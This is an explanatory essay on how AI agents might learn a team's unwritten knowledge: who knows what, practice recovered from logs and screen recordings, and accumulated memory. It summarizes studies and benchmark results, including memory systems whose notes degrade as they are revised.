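Context files rarely mention the people on a team, so an agent that needs an unwritten fact may not know whom to ask. Colleagues who have worked together for a while usually do. Psychologists call a group's shared knowledge of who knows what transactive memory, and it lets members rely on each other's expertise. *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Erber and Raymond, 1991) gives the example of a couple in a blackout. One partner doesn't know where the candles are but can find them by asking the other.

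Daniel Wegner, who developed the idea in the 1980s, compared people in such a relationship to computers with separate memories. Each computer can use the other's memory if it keeps a directory, a short record of what the other one contains. Wegner later named three processes that a group's memory depends on. All three could easily occur at the company with the invoicing code:

- Directory updating means learning who knows what. A developer finds out that Maria in accounting handles disputed invoices.
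- Information allocation means giving new information to the person who should remember it. When a customer tells the developer about a double charge, he forwards the message to Maria.
- Retrieval coordination means using the directory to plan how to find something. Six months later a manager asks about the double charge, and the developer sends her to Maria.

The developer never had to learn anything about the double charge itself. An agent in his place might save the complaint in its own notes, where Maria would never see it.

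People's first directories of who knows what are mostly guesses based on things like age and sex. Wegner and his co-authors describe three ways these directories improve. People agree on responsibilities, so whoever takes on the bills becomes the household's source on money. They notice who seems to know more about a subject. They also keep track of who had access to information, such as who took the phone call about Saturday's party.

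To test whether couples divide up remembering, the researchers recruited 59 couples who had been dating for at least three months. Some people worked with their partner and others with a stranger. Each pair studied 64 items from seven categories, such as food and history, without talking. The researchers told some pairs which person should remember which categories. The table shows how many items each pair recalled between them.

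| Pair | No categories assigned | Categories assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Couples | 31.4 | 23.8 |
| Strangers | 27.6 | 30.1 |

Without assigned categories, couples did somewhat better than strangers, though the researchers admit this difference was not very robust. Couples did much worse when categories were assigned, probably because the assignments clashed with the arrangement they already had. A team might have the same trouble if its manager announced that an agent would now track customer complaints. Wegner and colleagues warn that during such a change, each person may forget something because they expect the other to remember it. Team Agent caused a similar lapse when it reacted to a call for help and everyone else stayed silent.

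### Learning to build a radio

Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) applied the idea to work groups. They taught people to assemble a radio, some in groups and others individually. A week later, everyone worked in groups of three, first recalling the procedure and then building a radio. People who had trained in a group stayed in it, while those who had trained alone joined new groups. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios.

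This could have happened simply because those people knew each other and got along. So the researchers analyzed videotapes of the groups to test several social and cognitive explanations, and concluded that training together helped mainly by developing transactive memory. Their evidence for transactive memory was that members remembered different parts of the job, trusted one another's knowledge of radios, and worked together smoothly.

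In 2003 the management researcher Kyle Lewis turned these signs into a questionnaire for real teams. It has 15 items, answered on a five-point scale, according to a summary from UC San Diego. The items cover specialization, credibility and coordination. Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, caution that the scores are only indirect evidence and that no single score is enough. For example, a team can coordinate well because it has a good checklist.

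The questionnaire would therefore be a poor way to find out whether an agent knows whom to ask. A more direct test would be to take 20 questions from old tickets, ask the agent whom it would approach about each one, and compare its choices with the people who supplied the answers.

Transactive memory takes time to develop. Argote and Ren (2012) report that experience working together and team training consistently predict it, and that communication helps, especially early on. An agent that starts each session without memory never builds this experience. An agent that keeps notes may still have worked with only one member of the team.

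The directory also has to change when the team does. Lewis and Herndon describe an experiment in which groups lost one member and gained another. The groups tended to keep using the old division of knowledge, and their work suffered. When a coach had them pause to consider what the group now knew, they did better than groups whose membership hadn't changed. A team could likewise review its agent's list of contacts whenever somebody leaves.

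### What an organization chart leaves out

An organization chart can show an agent who heads the finance department, but it doesn't usually show who can settle a question about rounding, whose opinion the department head trusts, or who moved to another office last month. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over a decision and often belongs to whoever has the relevant knowledge. Maria may have no formal authority over refunds, but if her manager approves whatever she recommends, an agent with a question about refunds should start with her. Team Agent had information only about formal authority when it tagged a vice president in engineering bugs.

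An agent can find clues to real authority in other records. *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) points out that software was already building directories of experts from email records and document authorship in the 2000s. Such software can identify someone who probably knows about a subject, but a person still has to talk to them. An agent with access to a company's chat and code has more evidence, though each source can mislead it.

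| Record | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Organization chart | Who has the right to decide | That person may leave this kind of question to someone else |
| Code history | Who wrote or last changed something | The author may have left, or may only have renamed a file |
| Chat | Who answers questions, and whose answers end the discussion | The person who replies fastest may not know the most |
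| Approvals | Who signs off on a decision | The real decision may have come earlier, in a conversation |
| The agent's own notes | Who helped last time | That person may have changed jobs since |

If a question is worth interrupting someone for, the agent can also ask, "Are you the right person for this, and if not, who is?" One reply can correct a directory that the agent would otherwise have to piece together from months of chat. The agent should save the answer with a date so that it can judge in a later session whether the answer is still likely to be right.

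Colleagues also need to know what the agent knows. They can ask a new human colleague about earlier jobs and adjust their first impressions in casual conversation. An agent is harder to judge because it may have detailed notes on one customer and none on the next, and its answers may sound equally confident about both. A short public list of the projects and records an agent can access would help people decide when to rely on it.

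### A simple task that is hard to do in a company

*Harder than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026), a November paper from the AI company Mercor and Copenhagen Business School, distinguishes two kinds of difficulty. Technical task difficulty is what remains when a worker already has the goal, the information and the authority to act. Organizational task difficulty comes from having to find, reconcile or obtain those things from other people and activities, and a task can have a lot of one kind of difficulty and little of the other.

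Their example is a human resources employee who must determine workers' service dates after a merger. A service date is the date from which an employer counts someone's years of service, for instance to calculate a pension. The answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some sources may conflict, some information may be confidential, and there is a deadline.

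Suppose one of the workers, Ana, joined the acquired company in March 2015, left in 2018 and returned in June 2019. The handbook counts service from the day a person joined the present company, which for Ana would be January 2026, when the merger took effect. The benefits administrator's file begins with her return in June 2019. The merger agreement recognizes service with the acquired company but doesn't mention people who left and came back. The consultant who helped draft it remembers that both sides meant to include earlier periods, which would make the date March 2015.

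Once somebody has decided which rule applies, there is nothing to calculate. But first the agent has to find out that the consultant exists and who has the authority to act on what the consultant remembers. It could ask Ana's former manager about her first period at the company, but it can't send him the confidential agreement. If payroll needs the date by Friday and the consultant takes three days to reply, the agent also has to write to the consultant first. An agent that only looked in the handbook would produce a plausible date in seconds, but that date might leave out more than ten years of Ana's service.

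### What benchmarks test

Barres and colleagues looked for this kind of difficulty in 522 prominent benchmarks taken from two public indices, award-winning or highlighted conference papers, and AI companies' reports on their models. Claude Opus 5.5 read the paper or web page describing each benchmark and checked it for six organizational conditions: dependence on other people's work, scattered or conflicting information, authority, timing, differing interests, and circumstances that change during the task.

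Only 118 of the benchmarks (23%) were described as including any of the six, and 60 of those included just one. Almost no benchmarks involved work with colleagues. Of the 66 in which information was scattered, conflicting or tacit, 25 relied on conflicting sources that the agent already had, and only four involved knowledge held by colleagues. Authority appeared in 27, always as formal authority and most often as a written policy. None included someone who made the decision in practice without holding the title.

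The model worked from descriptions, so it could have missed conditions that a benchmark contains but its description omits. Its judgments were fairly stable. Two runs on 40 benchmarks agreed on 94% of these labels. Coverage is improving. One of 49 benchmarks published before 2023 included an organizational condition, compared with 42 of 129 published in the first ten months of 2026.

The lack of tests doesn't show that agents would fail at finding out who knows what, but the little direct evidence that exists is mostly old. TheAgentCompany, published in 2024, placed agents in a simulated software company where they had to contact colleagues by chat. In one task, the agent had to negotiate with a colleague whose equipment request was over budget. The benchmark's developers, as quoted by Barres and colleagues, took low scores on the tasks involving chat as a sign that language models "still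 lack communication skills". In the LHAW experiment, newer models did only slightly better on TheAgentCompany's tasks when they could ask questions. However, they had just one simulated user to ask, so they didn't have to work out who knew the answer.

τ²-bench, a 2025 customer service benchmark, isolates the effect of depending on someone else. When agents had to guide a simulated customer through a repair instead of doing everything themselves, success fell by 18% for GPT-4.1 and 25% for o4-mini, both now well out of date. Barres, who also led the benchmark work, and his colleagues recommend more tests like this, which keep the technical task much the same and change only the organizational conditions. Such tests usually use language models to play the other people, and nobody knows how well the models stand in for real colleagues.

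### Agents that ask other agents

If every employee has an agent with its own memory, an agent could ask a colleague's agent instead of interrupting the colleague. Sundaresan, who works at the Japanese technology company Rakuten, designed Hivemind for this purpose and described it in November 2026.

Suppose Alice is having trouble with a login system, and Bob solved the same problem three months ago with help from his agent. Alice and Bob have agreed to connect, and each has chosen which subjects to share. Alice's agent keeps a directory of the subjects in Bob's memory, which Hivemind refreshes daily. Her agent sends an encrypted question through a central server to Bob's system, which searches his saved notes and returns what it finds, attributed to him. If Bob has nothing useful but Carol might, his system can refer Alice's agent to her. The server passes messages along and records who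 is connected to whom, but it can't read the notes.

Sundaresan tested a prototype in nine scripted scenarios on one computer, with invented memories for Alice, Bob and Carol. All nine worked. In one, Alice's agent searched for a "compound registry" and found the right notes in Bob's memory under "drug-discovery", which matters because teams often have different names for the same thing. In others, the system withheld private notes and cut off Alice's access after Bob revoked it. The tests show that the software runs as designed, but it is still unknown whether it would help a company, because they included no real users and no comparison with another method.

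Sundaresan chose separate memories over one central store partly because he hypothesizes that people share less if their employer can see everything they contribute. The research he cites on workplace monitoring is mixed. The choice makes Hivemind least useful to newcomers, because the server has no list of people or subjects to browse and only people who already know each other can connect. A new employee's agent therefore starts with an empty directory.

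Hivemind also leaves out information allocation, the second of Wegner's three processes. It keeps a directory and uses it to route questions, but it doesn't send new information to the person who ought to have it. It also doesn't indicate how far to trust someone's knowledge. Bob's notes contain only what came up while he was working with his agent. If he has since learned that his solution causes a fault but never told the agent, Alice will get the old solution with his name on it. If she had asked Bob himself, he would probably have warned her, and each of them would have learned what the other was working on.

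## Can an agent learn local practice by watching people work?

Newcomers learn a lot by working alongside people who know more, often without asking them anything. In *Situated Learning* (1991), the anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning theorist Etienne Wenger called this legitimate peripheral participation. Newcomers start with real tasks on which a mistake does little harm and move toward full participation as they become more skilled. Among the Vai and Gola tailors of Liberia, for example, apprentices first sewed on buttons and hemmed cuffs, which are easy to redo, and only later learned to cut out a garment, when a mistake could waste the cloth. By then they had handled many finished garments and knew how the pieces fitted together.

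This kind of learning may involve little teaching, and it doesn't require a formal apprenticeship. *Stories from “Situated Learning”* reproduces the book's account of Yucatec midwives, who take on more of the work over many years. Teaching doesn't seem central to how they learn. Talking About Organizations notes that the book also discusses Alcoholics Anonymous, where longer-standing members shape how new ones learn.

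But newcomers need access to the work. In the book's example of failed training, some supermarkets put apprentice meat cutters at a wrapping machine, where they couldn't see experienced cutters at work. An agent that reads only closed tickets is in much the same position, because it doesn't see people working on them.

The management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi give a well-known example from business. In the 1980s the Japanese company Matsushita was developing a home bread machine, but its prototypes couldn't produce dough with the right texture. *A Japanese bread making experiment* (2011), a blog post that quotes Wikipedia, says that the software developer Ikuko Tanaka volunteered as an apprentice to the head baker of the Osaka International Hotel. A review of Nonaka and Takeuchi's book in strategy+business says that several engineers did so. Either way, the team learned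 from the apprenticeship that the baker gave the dough a special twist, and they tried to make the machine do the same.

Watching the baker was only part of how Tanaka learned. A video would also have shown the twist, along with hundreds of other movements. She had a machine that made bad dough, so she knew what problem she was trying to solve, and she could knead dough herself and compare the results.

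### Chats, event logs and tutorials

An agent can't learn a physical craft by working beside someone, but it can study the many records that office work leaves. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) extracted procedures from about 350,000 customer support transcripts. The researchers grouped the conversations by purpose and had a language model list the steps the employee took in each one. An algorithm then grouped similar sequences of steps, and a language model wrote one representative workflow for each group.

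This produced 858 groups, with about 400 conversations for each workflow. A summary of 400 conversations should describe the usual way of handling a request quite well, but it could easily leave out a step that staff take only at the end of the month.

Process mining uses an event log, the time-stamped record that software keeps of who did what, to reconstruct how work flows. *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records* (Bala, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 21,488 events recorded over eight years in Commitizen, an open-source project. The researchers' software assigned each of 589 accounts a role, such as technical writer or feature developer, and looked for typical sequences of activity in each role. Language models then turned the results into descriptions of agents and a working application.

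Ten students and teaching assistants rated the descriptions of four roles from 1 to 5. They found it clear what information each agent needed and what work it would do (a median of 4 for both). They found it much less clear when an agent could act without a person's approval (a median of 2, and 1.5 for the technical writer). The log may have contained too little evidence, since the project's 23 technical writers left only 71 events. But even a full log would record that someone published a page without recording who gave them permission.

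Some of the mined rules may only describe what people often did, because the software could treat a pattern as a rule if it held in as few as half of the cases.

*Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (2025) found that agents did better when they could draw on tutorial videos while working, and that the videos helped more than written tutorials or transcripts alone. But a public tutorial for a program is unlikely to show how a particular company uses it.

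### From a screen recording to a written procedure

To show an agent the company's own way, an employee can record themselves doing the task. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer tools for this, called Record & Replay and Record a skill. *Work2Skill* (2026), an October paper, describes a similar system in detail. Suppose an employee uses it to record how she submits an expense claim:

1. The system records her screen, mouse and keyboard. Where possible, it also saves the accessibility tree, a machine-readable description of the buttons and fields on the screen.
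2. It puts these records on one timeline and groups them into actions. A click at a particular point on the screen becomes a click on "Attach receipt".
3. A language model reads the task and the list of actions, looks at images of the important steps, and opens parts of the video when something is unclear.
4. The model drafts a skill. It replaces details such as an $84 taxi receipt with a general description, such as "each receipt for the trip", and keeps the order of the steps and the checks to make at the end.
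5. It returns to the recording to fill gaps in the draft. If the recording doesn't answer a question, the skill has to include something the agent can check on the screen or admit the limitation.
6. A program checks that the skill has the required parts. Nobody tests whether it works at this stage.

Another agent then receives the skill with its next request, but not the recording.

The researchers collected 350 successful demonstrations, totaling about eight and a half hours. They tested four models with and without the resulting skills. The table shows average scores out of 100 on 64 everyday office and personal tasks, and on altered versions of those tasks. One altered version changed the destination, date and seat preference for a flight.

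| Model | Original task, no skill | Original task, with skill | Altered task, no skill | Altered task, with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.7 | 85.3 | 73.5 | 81.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.5 | 86.2 | 83.3 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.4 | 44.6 | 42.9 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.3 | 34.1 | 27.8 | 36.3 |

The gains on altered tasks suggest that the models learned more than a fixed series of clicks. GPT-5.5 also completed 48% of the original tasks perfectly, up from 23%. On another 286 computer tasks, the skills raised the four models' average scores by 3 to 8 points.

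How much an agent learned depended heavily on which model wrote the skills from the recorded demonstrations. GPT-5.5 gained 10.5 points from skills it wrote itself, but only 1.1 points from skills that Qwen3.5-9B wrote from the same demonstrations. When GPT-5.5 wrote skills without the still images, it scored no better than with no skills at all.

A recording can add details that an experienced user knows but may not think to mention. For example, one skill for booking a restaurant included an instruction to recheck certain fields because they might reset when the agent moved between pages. But the requests in these tests already stated many of the requirements, including what not to do. One request for help with a tax return included an instruction not to submit it yet. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether an agent can learn an unwritten limit by watching someone respect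 it.

### An assistant that studied the best support staff

In customer support, an AI system can learn from how conversations turned out as well as from what people said. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied an assistant for support workers, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. The assistant ran on GPT-3, so the results come from an early period of language models. Its developer trained it on past chats labeled with outcomes, such as whether the worker had solved the problem, and gave more weight to chats by top performers. During a chat, it suggested replies and relevant technical documents, which workers could edit or ignore.

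The data covered 5,172 workers and 3 million chats. The company gave 1,636 of them access to the assistant at different times, mostly in the fall of 2020 and the following winter, so the researchers could compare changes in the performance of workers who had just received it with changes among those who didn't have it. Managers chose who got access first, but the researchers found similar results when they accounted for this.

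Workers with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%. The most skilled fifth showed no significant change in productivity, and their customer satisfaction and share of problems solved fell slightly. New workers with the assistant performed as well after two months as those without it did after more than six.

One would expect this pattern if the assistant were passing on top performers' methods, since top performers would have little to learn from them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared what workers wrote. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity between the chats of the most and least skilled workers rose from 0.55 to 0.61. For comparison, a skilled worker's own chats from before and after the assistant arrived had a similarity of only 0.67. The researchers call this "only suggestive", because the topics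 of the chats may also have changed.

When technical failures stopped the assistant from working, people who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Those who had followed its suggestions closely improved the most, and those who had often ignored them showed no improvement. Users seem to have learned something from the assistant, although failures were rare and the estimates are imprecise.

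A later experiment casts some doubt on what such assistants pass on. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen customer service workers at Alibaba access to an assistant that diagnosed problems and suggested solutions. The company had trained it partly on past service chats. Workers with access finished chats faster and received higher ratings, and the weakest workers improved the most. But their customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days. Among the top fifth of workers, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose, possibly because using the assistant disrupted how they handled several chats at once.

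In both studies, people decided what to send to the customer. Workers in the first study used 38% of the suggestions on average, so the results don't show how well the system would have done alone. Most office records also lack labels for how things turned out. A ticket may be marked "closed" before the accountants have discovered the problem.

### One release history, two rules

Suppose an agent that has never worked on the company's invoicing code reads its release history for early 2026.

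| Change | Ready | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Tax label | Wednesday, January 14 | The same day |
| Currency symbol | Friday, January 30 | Monday, February 2 |
| Discount field | Tuesday, February 10 | The same day |
| Late-fee formula | Friday, February 27 | Monday, March 2 |
| Address line | Wednesday, March 11 | The same day |

The real rule is that nobody releases invoicing changes in the last two days of a month, but a rule against releasing changes on Fridays also fits every row. The Friday rule is the more obvious guess for a model with general training, because many software teams avoid Friday releases so that nobody has to fix a bad one over the weekend.

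The mathematics of updating a belief shows why the history doesn't help:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (probability of the history under the Friday rule ÷ probability of the history under the month-end rule)

Suppose the agent initially considers the Friday rule six times as likely as the month-end rule. Both rules predict these five release dates equally well, so the fraction in brackets is 1 and the odds remain six to one, as they would after a hundred more rows like these. If the agent then finishes correcting the rounding error on Monday, March 30, it will probably release the correction that day, while the accountants are closing the books.

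A longer history might include a change that someone released on an ordinary Friday, which would eliminate the incorrect rule. But the agent still wouldn't know why the correct rule exists. It couldn't tell that the finance team can make exceptions, or that the quiet period should be longer if closing the books takes four days in December.

The history also leaves out options that people rejected. A developer may have wanted to release the late-fee formula on the evening of February 27, and an accountant may have talked him out of it on the phone. The ticket shows only that the change waited until Monday.

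A new developer working beside him might have overheard the call. If not, she could have asked why the change was waiting, or said on March 30 that she was about to release something and heard a colleague object. Like Tanaka, she could check her understanding of the work with someone who knew it better.

An agent can do something similar by looking for a case where the possible rules would lead to different actions. Before releasing the correction on March 30, it could ask, "You held changes on January 30 and February 27. Was that because they were Fridays, or because it was the end of the month?" The history gives the agent grounds to suspect an unwritten rule. It also lets the agent ask a better question than it otherwise could, and the answer is likely to include the reason.

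### Recording employees at Meta

Recording more of what people do might recover some of the missing reasons, but employees may object. In April 2026 Meta told its US employees it would install software to capture their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots (Roytburg 2026, in Fortune, citing Reuters). The company wanted the data to train AI agents. It said its models still struggled with basic parts of using a computer, such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts.

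Employees could not opt out at first. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), they worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared they were helping to train their replacements. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a memo by Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, that described a future where agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review it. More than 1,800 employees eventually signed a petition to end the program.

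A Meta spokesperson said the data was only for training AI, not for surveillance or performance reviews, according to heise online's *Meta records employee mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training*. In June the company let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, according to a memo seen by the BBC and reported in Toohey (2026), *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. Opponents said this was not enough.

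Later that month, Meta suspended the program after an engineer found that people across the company could access the collected data, including private conversations. In mid-September, Business Standard reported that the program was still suspended and that participation would be optional if it returned. Meta had not explained how it used the data or whether it had trained any models on it.

Meta's stated aim was to teach models how people use computers in general, but software that records everything employees do will pick up local practice too. It will also pick up private conversations, where people often explain the reasons for that practice. A demonstration that an employee chooses to record is much less intrusive, but it leaves out whatever she doesn't think to show.

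## Can an agent's accumulated memory replace years on the job?

An agent can learn from a recording of how someone else did a task. It can also learn from its own work by saving notes on what went well or badly and reading them before later tasks.

### From a finished task to a lesson

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, describe a typical system. Suppose the coding agent used it while correcting the rounding error in the invoices:

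1. The system searches its memory for past tasks that resemble the new one and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions. At first there are none.
2. The agent corrects the error, runs the tests and releases the correction.
3. A language model reads the request and the record of what the agent did, and judges whether the agent succeeded. It has no answer key.
4. A language model turns the record into lessons. A success provides a strategy to repeat, and a failure provides a mistake to avoid. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and the details. One might explain that the error appears only when an invoice has several lines.
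5. The system adds the lessons to memory, leaving earlier ones as they are, and can retrieve them for later tasks.

If the agent did all this on March 30, the third step would probably go wrong. The judge would count the release as a success because the tests passed and nothing in the record shows that the accountants were closing the books. The agent might then save a lesson recommending same-day releases.

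In September 2025, the method raised the success rate on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, from 40.5% to 48.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A system that reused records of past tasks instead of lessons gained less than two percentage points. When the agent attempted each task five times and compared the attempts before writing its lessons, the success rate rose another 2 to 3 points.

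### What happens when an agent rewrites its notes

A memory that only grows will eventually become too long to read, so many systems have a model revise it. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can fail, using a test of Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method in which a model rewrites all its notes after every task. On AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates everyday apps such as email, the notes grew to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy reached 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, about a paragraph. Accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had achieved with no notes at all.

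Their alternative, published in October 2025, is ACE, the playbook method that later competed with RIZZ. In ACE, a Generator attempts the task, a Reflector draws lessons from the attempt, and a Curator writes them as short, separate entries. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it proved helpful or harmful. Ordinary software then merges the new entries into the playbook and removes near-duplicates, so no model has to rewrite the whole playbook.

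With DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4% to 59.4% when the Reflector could see correct answers. It reached 57.2% without them, because the agent could still observe whether its code ran. Labeling items in financial documents gives no such signal. When the agent learned while doing that task, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% with correct answers but fell to 67.3% without them.

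Correct answers don't always prevent the damage either. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (May 2026) gave GPT-5.4 a set of 19 pattern puzzles that it could already solve without memory. The model updated its lessons after each puzzle and was given the correct solution every time. After ten rounds, it solved only 53% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

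They also let four newer models manage their own memories over 400 steps. The table shows accuracy on a larger stream of such puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The models sometimes merged lessons from problems that were not really alike, or dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. The same could easily happen to the month-end rule. After a few revisions, "Don't release invoicing changes in the last two days of a month, because the accountants are closing the books, unless finance agrees" might become "avoid releases at month end", which would hold up other teams' work.

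Some revision is still necessary, because first impressions can be wrong. *Use and Disuse* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated household that ran out of moves while looking for an apple and a potato. After it found such objects in later episodes, its memory was updated to attribute the earlier failures to the number of moves searching took. An agent can make this kind of correction more safely if it also keeps the original records. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that such records alone were competitive with the lesson-writing methods they tested, a better result for raw records than Ouyang and colleagues had reported.

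### Does experience help with the next task?

Experience seems to help most when the next task closely resembles the last one, though the studies also differ in their models and feedback.

The easiest case is staying on the same task. ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026), published in July, gives agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks in areas such as software, science and professional work. They can submit work for scoring as they go. Average scores closely followed this curve:

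score after time *t* = *S* ÷ (1 + (*m* ÷ *t*)^β)

Here *S* is the highest score the model approaches, *m* is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β controls how steeply the score rises. Most of the progress comes early. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve.

To test whether a rising best score simply reflects more chances to get lucky, the researchers gave Opus 4.8 the same 12 hours on 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six fresh two-hour starts. The continuous run scored an average of 43.0, compared with 36.1 for the best of the six starts, so luck alone doesn't explain the progress. But the continuous run also kept its files, so part of its lead may come from having half-finished work to build on.

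The agents also got far more feedback than they would get in an office. In one 12-hour run, an agent using GPT-5.5 submitted its reconstruction of a gravitational wave signal 224 times, and only 27 of those submissions noticeably improved its best score.

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) studied recurring tasks. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested. An agent attempted each of 97 banking requests from simulated customers four times, and could always search about 700 policy documents. After each attempt, it received either no feedback, a verdict of right or wrong, or a verdict plus the correct sequence of actions if it had failed. It then wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that".

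| Model | Feedback | Average success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Verdict | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Verdict and correction | 17.0% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Verdict and correction | 39.7% | 62 |

With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth. It learned less from verdicts, but what it learned was more stable. After solving a task, it solved the same task on the next attempt 88% of the time with verdicts and 65% with corrections. This may be because verdicts mostly confirmed solutions the agent had found itself, while corrections also gave it solutions to tasks it couldn't solve on its own.

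Tablan and colleagues argue that the agent did more than look up answers it had been given, because each conversation was different and the agent had to recognize when a rule applied. But they did not test new kinds of request, and the feedback was always immediate and correct.

In *The Agent's First Day*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026) made an agent a trainee in a simulated office, with jobs such as checking transactions and attending meetings. On Day 1, it worked through a series of two to six tasks, learned which checkpoints it had missed, and wrote lessons. On Day 2, it faced the same types of task in the same order, but with different details. The January study covered 50 such series. The table shows the average share of checkpoints passed.

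| Model | Tasks | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Easy | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | Hard | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Easy | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Hard | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Experience made the agent worse at easy tasks and slightly better at hard ones. Fu and colleagues think easy tasks produced few failures and so few lessons, which could mislead the agent when it ran into trouble at a different point the next day. The gains on hard tasks are small enough to be due to chance, and both models were already old.

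On a set of hard tasks, hints written by the researchers raised GPT-4o's score from 0.24 to 0.83, while repeated rounds of learning on its own added only 0.04. The hints supplied missing information but also did some of the planning, so the result doesn't show which of the two the agent needed more.

*AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether experience carries over to new problems. In one part, an agent reads an incomplete story and can ask up to 20 questions to work out the hidden explanation. The researchers compared the agent's score on a story with no preparation to its score on the same story after six others, whose solutions it had seen. The stories were different, so only a better way of asking questions could carry over.

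| Model | No earlier stories | After six stories | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.6 | 44.4 | +2.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 24.5 | 37.1 | +12.6 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 32.2 | 36.3 | +4.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 22.4 | 18.5 | −3.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Thinking | 9.4 | 15.3 | +5.9 |

Only Qwen's gain is clearly more than chance, but it did far better, scoring about 86, when it could read a complete set of good questions and answers for the story.

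Another part of the benchmark taught seven models a computation and then tested them on new inputs. Qwen solved 94% of the new problems after seeing a worked example with an explanation and code, but 6% after seeing only the example's answer. GPT-5.4 solved 78% with the full example and 34% with only the answer. The full example made the task much easier because the models could adapt its code, but a good written procedure helps a newcomer in the same way.

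In the last part, ten models ran a simulated vending business for a year. This part had no comparison without experience, so it is weaker evidence about learning, but it shows that the final result can be good even when the year went badly. In a version without mishaps such as machine faults, Doubao finished with a $495 profit, though its running balance averaged a loss of $10.

Newer models may learn more from experience. On 18 EdgeBench tasks where models started with similar scores, their gains over two hours doubled roughly every three months between September 2025 and April 2026. This trend is for learning within a single task and may not hold for learning between tasks.

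### Remembering a rule and acting on it

Many tests of agent memory measure only whether the agent can recall a fact. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, a review from October 2026, argues that recall is not enough and separates four conditions. In the case of the month-end rule, the rule has to stay in memory, and the agent has to retrieve it when preparing a release, take it into account, and get a better result by doing so.

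Suppose the memory keeps 90% of the rules people teach the agent. The agent retrieves 80% of those at the right moment and takes 70% of the retrieved rules into account, and 90% of the rules it uses lead to a better result. The share of rules that make a difference is then

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.45

Never losing a stored rule would raise this only to 0.50, while using every retrieved rule would raise it to 0.65. The review therefore suggests looking for the weakest step before buying more storage.

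*Can an LLM dream?* (2026) reports a November experiment in which an agent was better at recalling what it had learned than at acting on it. With a cleanly rewritten text memory, the agent correctly answered 71% of questions about earlier sessions. In similar tasks, it acted on 64% of what it had learned about its user, and in different tasks, 53%. These are averages over only three histories, and the results varied a lot between them.

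To find out what memory contributes, the review recommends running the same agent with its memory and with its memory wiped:

contribution of memory = score with memory − score after a reset

The largest test of agents on connected professional work does not yet include this comparison. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), also published in October, contains 120 tasks with five levels each, covering 89 professional roles. In one task, an engineer's assistant reviews fixes to a chip design and later has to use its findings to write a notice for customers. Agents keep their notes throughout and must pass each level to reach the next. Of the 17 combinations of model and harness, Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, passing 47.7% of levels when it could revise failed work once after feedback. It completed all five levels in 28 of the tasks.

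These scores combine skill, persistence and learning. An agent that learned nothing could still do well if it were good enough at each job, and one that learned a lot could fail because the later levels are harder. A company can avoid this problem by running the reset comparison on its own old tickets. The review also suggests adding a copy that reads the full past records, to see whether the lessons add anything beyond those records.

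### Memory compared with tenure

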